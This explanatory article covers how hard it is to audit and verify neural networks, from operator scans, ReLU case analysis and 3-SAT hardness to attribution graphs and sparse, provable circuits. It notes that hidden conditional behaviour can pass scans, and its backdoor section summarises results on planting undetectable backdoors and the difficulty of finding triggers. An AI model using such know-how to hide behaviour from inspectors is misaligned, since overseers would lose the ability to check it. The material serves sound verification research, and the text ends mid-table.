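Many of the operations an audit flags will be harmless. Language models often use comparisons to keep later words from affecting how earlier ones are processed. The developer of the max network might also have written the input check with `torch.cond` and put the matrix multiplications in one of its two branches. The ONNX file would then contain a `Less` and an `If`, and the audit would flag the check that makes the network safer. ONNX also stores the branches of an `If` as separate graphs inside the node. The script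 above counts only top-level operations, so it would miss both matrix multiplications. A proper audit has to search the inner graphs too.

The reverse error, passing a model that has unwanted behaviour, is more serious. A developer can build hidden conditional behaviour from ordinary operators, so a model that contains it can still pass a scan. These audits take little effort and can catch a wrong file, a careless export or a crude modification, but they cannot show that a model is free of unwanted behaviour.

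### What a perfect recovery contains

Suppose that the max network arrives as a bare executable and that a decompiler recovers it without a single mistake. The inspector then has:

```
MatMul   W1 = [[1, -1], [0, 1]]
Relu
MatMul   W2 = [1, 1]
```

The recovered information is more useful than machine code because the inspector can use it to rebuild the network in PyTorch and calculate gradients, or save the network as an ONNX file and give it to a verifier. Liu and colleagues used their recovered models to search for adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In 20 minutes they found about 151 times as many as they could by only feeding inputs to the executables and observing the outputs.

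But the recovered network is only three operators and a table of numbers, and it doesn't contain the word "maximum". The inspector has to do the same algebra as someone who started with the original file. For VGG16, an image classifier that BTD recovered from executables, the listing would have 41 operators and 138,357,544 numbers.

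## Why a network's behaviour does not reduce to short logical rules

An inspector who has the operators and the weights could try to translate them into logic. This works well for the max network, since "if x1 is larger, return x1, otherwise return x2" covers everything it does. Larger networks are harder to translate because some have no short set of rules, and others have a short description that would take far too long to find.

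### A ReLU as a choice between two cases

ReLU is the only part of the max network that is not linear, and logic can express it with an "or". If h is the number that goes in and r the number that comes out, then:

```
(h >= 0 and r = h)  or  (h <= 0 and r = 0)
```

Both alternatives apply when h is 0, which does no harm because both give r = 0. The whole network, for inputs between 0 and 1, becomes:

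```
0 <= x1 <= 1  and  0 <= x2 <= 1
and  h1 = x1 - x2
and  h2 = x2
and  ((h1 >= 0 and r1 = h1) or (h1 <= 0 and r1 = 0))
and  ((h2 >= 0 and r2 = h2) or (h2 <= 0 and r2 = 0))
and  y = r1 + r2
```

To check the property that y is at most 1, one adds the line `and y > 1` and looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. Since x2 is never negative, r2 always equals h2, so only the ReLU on h1 is undecided. That leaves two cases:

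```
x1 >= x2  and  y = (x1 - x2) + x2 = x1
x1 <= x2  and  y = 0 + x2 = x2
```

Neither case allows y to exceed 1, so the property is true. Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called linear programming can solve quickly.

The formula's size grows only in proportion to the size of the network (Wurm, 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*). But it is hardly easier to read than the graph, because it contains every weight and all the intermediate values, such as h1 and r2. Getting rules about the inputs and the output alone requires going through the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰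 cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many combinations may be impossible. Of the distance network's four combinations, only two are real cases, because h2 is always −h1. In a large network, someone first has to find out which combinations are impossible, and that can be most of the work.

### Branches in a program and cases in a network

A network becomes hard to analyse when many ReLUs depend on the same inputs and later layers mix their results. A large number of cases is not enough by itself. For example, a network might take 300 inputs between 0 and 1, subtract 0.5 from each, apply ReLU and add up the results. Each ReLU can be active or inactive regardless of the others, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The largest possible output is still easy to calculate, because each input affects only its own ReLU and adds at most 0.5 to the sum, which gives a maximum of 150.

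Ordinary programs also have many paths, but programmers rarely have to think about all of them together. In an online shop's code, for example, one branch might set the shipping cost and a later one the tax. A reader can check the first branch, remember only that the shipping cost is never negative, and move on to the second. Trained networks can rarely be checked one part at a time like this, because they use the same weights for every input.

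Even in the max network, this sharing means that changing one case can break another. Suppose a developer wants the network to return 0 instead of x2 whenever x2 is the larger input. In Python, the developer would change one branch. In the network, x2 reaches the output through the second entry of W2, so the developer might set that entry to 0. The network then returns 0 when x2 is larger, as intended, but it returns x1 − x2 instead of x1 when x1 is larger.

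Networks are in one respect easier to verify than programs. Singh and colleagues note that program verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every property of every program. Loops are a large part of the reason, and most networks have none. For a ReLU network and linear constraints, one can always get an answer eventually by checking every case.

### A small network that needs half a million rules

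The distance network computes exclusive OR when its inputs are 0 or 1. In a chain of copies, each copy after the first takes the previous copy's output and one new input. The final output is 1 exactly when an odd number of the inputs are 1. For 20 inputs, the chain has 19 copies and 38 ReLUs in total.

Describing this network with rules of the form "if x1 = 1 and x4 = 0 and x7 = 1, the output is 1" takes 524,288 rules. A rule that leaves out any of the 20 inputs is wrong, because changing that input changes the output. Each correct rule therefore includes all 20 inputs and covers only one combination of their values. Half of the 2²⁰ combinations give the output 1, and each needs its own rule.

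The same behaviour can be described in English in one line, "the number of ones is odd". Whether a network has a short description depends on the language used, and rules that only test individual inputs are poorly suited to counting. An inspector has to think of the right concept before checking it against the weights. Oddness is easy to guess, but many networks may rely on concepts that have no name.

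### A logic puzzle written as a network

Sometimes a short description exists but is hard to find. The SAT ReLU benchmark, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, consists of 100 networks that encode problems from Boolean logic. The problems are of a type called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and clauses that each join three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this example:

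```
(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)
```

To turn the formula into a network, give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause a ReLU. Following the recipe in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the result is:

```
c1 = ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
c2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 + x3 - 1)
c3 = ReLU(x2 - x3 - x4)
y1 = 1 - c1 - c2 - c3
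```

If X1, X2 and X3 are all false, c1 is 1. If any of them is true, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so c1 is 0. The other two lines work the same way, except that a negated variable such as "not X1" counts as 1 − x1. Each c is therefore 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true, so y1 equals 1 only if every clause is true.

However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, all the ReLUs return 0, and y1 is 1. This would happen for any 3-SAT formula, including a contradictory one. The network needs a second output that detects such inputs:

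```
y2 = sum over all inputs of  ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1)
```

Each term equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on. It is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Three inputs show how the two outputs work together:

| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | c1, c2, c3 | y1 | y2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | All clauses are true |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | The second clause is false |
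| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | Not a choice of true and false |

The property "for all inputs between 0 and 1, y1 is below 1 or y2 is above 0" holds exactly when the logic puzzle has no solution. A counterexample, such as the first row of the table, is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that determines whether the property holds therefore also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

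A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, because each clause needs one ReLU and each variable needs two for the second output. The example has 3 clauses and 4 variables, so its network has 3 + 8 = 11 hidden units. The largest formulas in the competition have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, so their networks have at most 700 hidden units. Writing down the network takes almost no time, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

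Half of the formulas in the benchmark have a solution and half do not. The organisers know which is which, so they can catch verifiers that give wrong answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains how to produce unsolvable formulas for its own version of the benchmark. The generator starts with the contradiction "X1 and not X1". It then repeatedly picks a clause C and replaces it with two clauses, "C or Xk" and "C or not Xk", which together mean the same as C. After a few hundred steps, the formula fills a network with hundreds of hidden units. The network's behaviour still has a short description, which is that no true-or-false input satisfies every clause, but someone who receives only the weights has to rediscover the contradiction.

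### NP-completeness

3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, and every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into 3-SAT. No known method solves all 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length), and most computer scientists believe none exists. Katz and colleagues used a translation like the one above to argue that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is also NP-complete.

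The result stands, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. One concerned the test that keeps inputs close to 0 or 1. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues required that

```
max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε) <= ε
```

For x = 0.5, the left side is 0, so the test accepts inputs it should reject. It accepts every x between 0 and 1.

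The other gap concerned the claim that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but did not show that the input can be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that states which of its two cases applies to each ReLU, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time if their number stays below some fixed limit, however large the matrices grow.

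Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

An outside inspector can quickly check a reported violation of a property, but checking a reported proof may take much longer. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, apart from questions of rounding. When a property is true, there may be no comparably short evidence, and a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Proving properties belongs to the class co-NP, the counterpart of NP, and most researchers expect that the hardest problems in co-NP have no short certificates.

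All this assumes that the weights are known. If memory faults could change each weight slightly, the output contains products of unknown weights, and the cases are no longer linear. Wurm proves that deciding whether such faults could make a network unsafe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem most researchers believe is harder than NP. The result holds even for networks with no ReLUs or other nonlinear functions.

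### Are trained networks this hard?

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size to verify, and a trained network need not resemble an encoded logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks, which reduced the number of cases by a factor of ten or more. If a property covers only a small set of inputs, such as slight variations of one image, many ReLUs may be fixed as active or inactive before the search begins.

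Counts of linear regions also support this reply. A linear region is a set of inputs for which every ReLU stays in the same case, so the network acts as a single linear function on that set. The max network has two on the unit square. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a randomly initialised network with n neurons and d inputs has, on average, at most about nᵈ regions. In their experiments the count stayed close to this during training, even when they trained networks to memorise random data. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so the estimate is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, which is far smaller than 2³⁰⁰.

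The bound is much less reassuring for networks with many inputs. A small 32 × 32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and 300³⁰⁷² is far more than 2³⁰⁰, so the bound rules nothing out. The SAT networks fit this pattern, because they get harder as the number of inputs grows.

One might also suspect that hard networks depend on very precise weights, like the exact ones and minus ones in the logic puzzle, and that a little noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea mathematically. He starts from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses false whatever values one chooses. It is already NP-hard to tell these two groups apart. His network for such a formula has a maximum output of

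```
(m - u) / 3
```

where u is the smallest number of clauses that must be false. The maximum therefore differs by at least m/30 between the two groups. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias also shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but by too little to close the gap. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for 64 clauses.

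Therefore, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no verifier can always give the right answer and also be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian's theorem removes one reason for thinking that typical trained networks must be easy to verify, though he does not claim that they are hard. One still has to try verifying a particular trained network to find out how hard it is.

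### Explaining one decision and finding planted behaviour

An inspector might try to explain a particular decision instead of describing the whole network. One precise form of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. With inputs of 0 or 1, the max network returns 1 for (1, 1), and "x1 = 1" is a sufficient reason. For the distance network and the input (1, 0), neither value is sufficient without the other.

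Checking that a set of input values is a sufficient reason for an output means proving that the output stays the same for all values of the remaining inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with binary inputs. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder still and belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP in which even checking a proposed answer can require solving a co-NP problem.

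The same paper partly supports the common view that simpler models are easier to explain. For a decision tree, checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for the slightly more general diagrams the paper uses in place of trees, so explanations of a model that a person can read may still be hard to compute.

Backdoors, which somebody plants on purpose, lead to similar problems. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. To find a backdoor, an inspector has to determine whether any single trigger works on all the relevant inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is also complete for Σ₂ᵖ if the trigger's values come from a finite set. If a widely held belief in complexity theory is true, an inspector cannot solve it with a polynomial number of calls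 to a tool that checks robustness (whether small changes to an input leave the output the same).

According to Wurm's summary, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. The theorem applies to networks built in a particular way. Wurm's own result needs no cryptographic assumption but concerns the worst case, so many actual backdoors may be easy to find.

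### Decision diagrams

A different approach is to translate the network once into a form in which later questions are easy. A binary decision diagram tests one input at a time and follows an arrow for 0 or for 1 until it reaches the output. For the max network with inputs of 0 or 1, the diagram is:

```
test x1:  if 1, output 1
          if 0, test x2:  if 1, output 1
                          if 0, output 0
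```

Paths that need the same tests from some point on can share them, which often saves a lot of space. For the network that checks whether the number of ones is odd, the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so with 20 inputs it has 39 tests, compared with 524,288 rules.

If all paths test the inputs in the same order, one can answer many questions about the function in time roughly proportional to the size of the diagram. One can check whether the output is ever 1 by looking for a path that leads to 1, and count the inputs that produce a 1 by adding up the inputs that follow each such path. One can also check whether two networks compute the same function by comparing their smallest diagrams, because each function has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order.

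However, for some SAT networks, the diagram is either very large or takes very long to find. Otherwise, one could quickly solve any 3-SAT formula by building the diagram and looking for a path.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) translates networks whose inputs and hidden values are all binary into decision diagrams. A single neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and compares the sum with a threshold, so its diagram only needs to track the running sum. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, there are at most 101 possible sums at each step. A diagram that follows a layer of ten such neurons all at once may need to track ten sums, which makes up to 101¹⁰ combinations.

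The method worked on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one comparison, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in how many pixels had to change before their answers did. The diagram lets a computer easily answer questions about the network if someone knows which questions to ask, but a diagram with a million tests is no easier for a person to read than a million weights.

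### Russell's argument about general rules

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the lack of short rules as a weakness of the networks themselves. He argues that a network is a circuit of fixed size, and that circuits are a clumsy way to express general rules. Python's `max` uses a loop to handle a list of any length, whereas the max network handles exactly two numbers. Adding a third number requires another copy of the same arithmetic, with the first result as one of its inputs, and 100 numbers require 99 copies. If each copy has to be learned separately, training needs many more examples than one would expect for such a short rule, and some copies may be wrong.

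Russell's main evidence comes from the board game Go. Stones of the same colour that touch each other form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The definition of a group is naturally recursive, since a stone belongs to a group if it touches a stone of the same colour that belongs to it, and groups can have any shape. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The trained program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by surrounding a large ring-shaped group that KataGo did not recognise as being in danger. Human players learned the same method and also won with it. Russell thinks this suggests that KataGo never learned what a group is and relies on an approximation that fails on unusual shapes.

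However, circuits can express this rule. A circuit can mark a stone, then mark every adjacent stone of the same colour, and repeat. A Go board has 361 points, so the whole group is marked after at most 360 rounds. That comes to about 130,000 simple updates, which is not much for a modern network, although a network with only a few dozen layers could not do it this way. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what training tends to find than about what circuits can represent. It also applies less directly to language models, which run the same network again for each new piece of text and can use their earlier output as working notes.

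Another possible explanation is that ring-shaped groups were rare in the games against itself that KataGo learned from. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weakness by training on attacks that use these groups and by replacing the network with a different type. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence, mostly with other versions of the ring attack. Training on more examples was evidently not enough, at least in the amounts they tried. Both types of network also learned in much the same way, so the experiments do not show that the circuit's fixed size is to blame.

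## Looking for the algorithm in the weights

To find out whether a Go program such as KataGo represents the concept of a group, researchers would have to locate that concept in its weights. The nodes of the compiled graph are the wrong units for this search because one node, such as a matrix multiplication, can cover a whole layer with thousands of neurons. Even a single neuron rarely corresponds to one concept.

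A feature is a meaningful quantity that a network represents. The distance between x1 and x2 is a feature of the distance network, but neither hidden neuron contains it on its own. Neuron r1 equals the distance when x1 is larger, and r2 equals it when x2 is larger, so a reader has to consider both together.

A neuron can also take part in several features, which allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer passes on only two numbers but has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own pair of numbers:

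```
A:  ( 1.0,   0    )
B:  (-0.5,   0.87 )
C:  (-0.5,  -0.87 )
```

If only A is present, the layer outputs (1, 0). To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers it receives by that feature's pair, adds the products and applies ReLU. The test for A gives 1. For B and C, the products add up to −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The tests work equally well when only B or only C is present. If A and B are both present, the layer outputs the sum of their pairs, (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give about 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best when the features rarely occur together, as most topics in a text probably do.

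This arrangement is called superposition. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give it as a likely reason why neurons in language models respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. In the example, the first number is part of all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

### A graph of features

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build a second graph whose nodes are features. They do this for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Its layers read from this list and add to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately and are built like the max network but much wider.

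The researchers first train a replacement for the MLP layers, a "cross-layer transcoder". It has many more units than the MLPs have neurons, so that each unit can specialise in one feature. For layer l, with residual stream x_l and MLP output y_l, it computes:

```
a_l  =  JumpReLU(E_l * x_l)
y_l  ≈  D_1l * a_1  +  D_2l * a_2  +  ...  +  D_ll * a_l
```

The matrix E_l reads features from the residual stream, and the D matrices turn features from this layer and all earlier ones into an approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty for active features, so only a few are active at a time.

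The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its average reconstruction error is 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a smaller, 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5%. When researchers replaced the smaller model's MLPs with this transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match rate over all text may well be higher.

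A replacement that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that correct the transcoder's mistakes. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the original model's values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of the error nodes.

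The next step is to trace how features influence each other. With attention fixed, the influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

```
edge from s to t  =  (activity of s) * (weight from s to t)
```

An attribution graph connects the tokens of the prompt to the output through features and error nodes. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so a person groups features with similar roles and names each group.

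### Testing the graph

The last step is to check the graph against the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same answer in a different way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

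The researchers then changed these features inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this result.

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

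Arithmetic allows stricter tests, because researchers can plot a feature's activity for every pair of two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths and combines them at the end. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. However, when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

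The arithmetic of the network helps explain why it needs intermediate steps. Suppose that one feature were to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input would be a contribution g from the first number plus a contribution h from the second, and these satisfy:

```
[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)]  =  [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]
```

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Haiku avoids this with features for particular combinations, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which later features group by sum.

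Labelling features is error-prone even in arithmetic. Working only from text examples, the researchers had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where no one can plot every case.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the method holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

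In another example, someone sends a request with scrambled spelling for a program that steals passwords. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for a safety inspector, because attackers often use unusual inputs and the transcoder is least accurate on inputs unlike its training data.

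The researchers also compared the effects of changing a feature in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew much larger over further layers. A graph may therefore show the main steps correctly but still get details wrong.

Each attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas a safety property covers a whole set of inputs. The transcoder also has weights between features that are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that never occur together in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out using statistics on which features occur together. This makes the remaining connections easier to read, but an unusual input could still activate both features in a removed connection, so a proof about every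 input would have to include the removed connections too.

Outside researchers can try the method on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes attribution graphs, displays them and lets users change features to test an explanation.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can try to train networks that are easier to interpret, rather than only analyzing them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated features.

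The models learned to continue Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself. They removed nodes by fixing them at their average activity and stopped when the model's error on the task reached a chosen limit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

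The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the other neuron from there. As a program, this would be roughly:

```
def closing_mark(tokens):
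    i = position_of_opening_mark(tokens)
    return '"' if kind(tokens[i]) > 0 else "'"
```

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit consists of the model's own weights and works on all the prompts in the task. The researchers also checked that the model depends on the circuit by removing only its nodes, and performance dropped sharply.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing correct answers, because several different mechanisms might produce those answers.

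Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, and knowing the task helped. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. The components of the bracket circuit have about 1,500 such connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

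Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model.

Sparse models may still help explain dense ones. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to print the other mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

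*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. The comparison included Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. One can also explain each weight in the max network, for example "−1 subtracts x2 from x1", so sparse training seems to restore some of the legibility of hand-written weights.

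### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong on untested inputs. A proof would settle whether it holds for all of them, and a good explanation should shorten the proof by identifying which cases can be treated alike. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a task similar to the max network's. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

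The researchers found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so for the input (40, 40, 40, 41), the 41 gets about 53% of the attention even though 40 appears three times. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but this only matters if all four numbers are that small.

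Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation returns a number no greater than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model's weights gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

One can find the model's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. But each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

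A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. For the input (10, 20, 41, 12), the model's output depends on a weighted average over the four numbers. Roughly speaking, with the 41 and the final 12 fixed, if the model is right when the other two numbers are both 10 and when they are both 20, it must also be right when one is 10 and the other is 20. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, allowing for the worst order. This takes about four million times fewer operations but guarantees only 95.3% accuracy.

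Small numbers get little attention, so the researchers shortened the proof further by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike and assuming the worst case for what the head copies from them. The table compares the results, averaged over the 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model's workings | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The structure of the attention head | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
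| The explanation of what the head does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof has to use the worst case for everything it does not calculate. For example, if y is between 0 and 63, and one part of the model contributes y while another contributes −y, the total is always 0. But the separate minimums of the two parts are 0 and −63, so adding them guarantees only that the total is at least −63. Verifiers that use bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's values layer by layer, can lose precision in a similar way. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimum. Without this correction, the guarantee is the 34.9% in the last row.

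More accurate explanations generally gave higher guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption was nearly true of all the models, and among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fit it more closely.

### The unexplained remainder

The assumption about attention leaves out very little, because the size-dependent part of the matrix that determines attention is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part. But this matrix is the product of several smaller ones, and multiplying them out takes many operations. When the researchers simplified each one separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

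Worst-case errors grow quickly because the individual errors might all have the same sign. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel. If the signs are unknown, a proof must allow for a total of 1. Later layers in a deep network can also amplify the total.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, even an excellent account of the main algorithm would not lead to a short proof, because the proof would still need to check whatever that account leaves out, number by number. They suggest that future work might replace strict guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. This would be a substantial concession for safety, since an adversary may look for atypical inputs.

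Their guarantees also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, whereas a property of the kind defined at the start allows none. The guarantees may be more useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them this way, using the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity. It lists two later papers that use the method.

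### Circuits with a guarantee

One can also prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the network it comes from, which is a more modest claim than one about the whole network's behaviour. In the max network, the circuit that consists of x2 and r2, with r1 fixed at 0, outputs x2. It matches the network exactly on every input where x2 is the larger number, so a researcher who tested only such inputs would think it explained the whole network.

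Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check a circuit on every input in a region. They place the network and the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and check whether their outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance. For the max network, the outputs differ by r1, or max(0, x1 − x2). If each number in the input (0.25, 0.75) can change by up to 0.2, x1 is at most 0.45 and x2 is at least 0.55, so r1 is always 0 and the circuit matches the network exactly. If each number can change by up to 0.3, x1 can reach 0.55 while x2 falls to 0.45, and the outputs can differ by 0.1.

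Hadad and colleagues used two methods to look for circuits in small image classifiers and other vision networks. One method removed components as long as the remaining circuit still matched the network on sample images. The other removed a component only if a verifier could prove that the remaining circuit still matched the network in a small region around each image. For each dataset, they produced 100 circuits with each method.

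| Images | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Average size, sampled / proven | Average time, sampled / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
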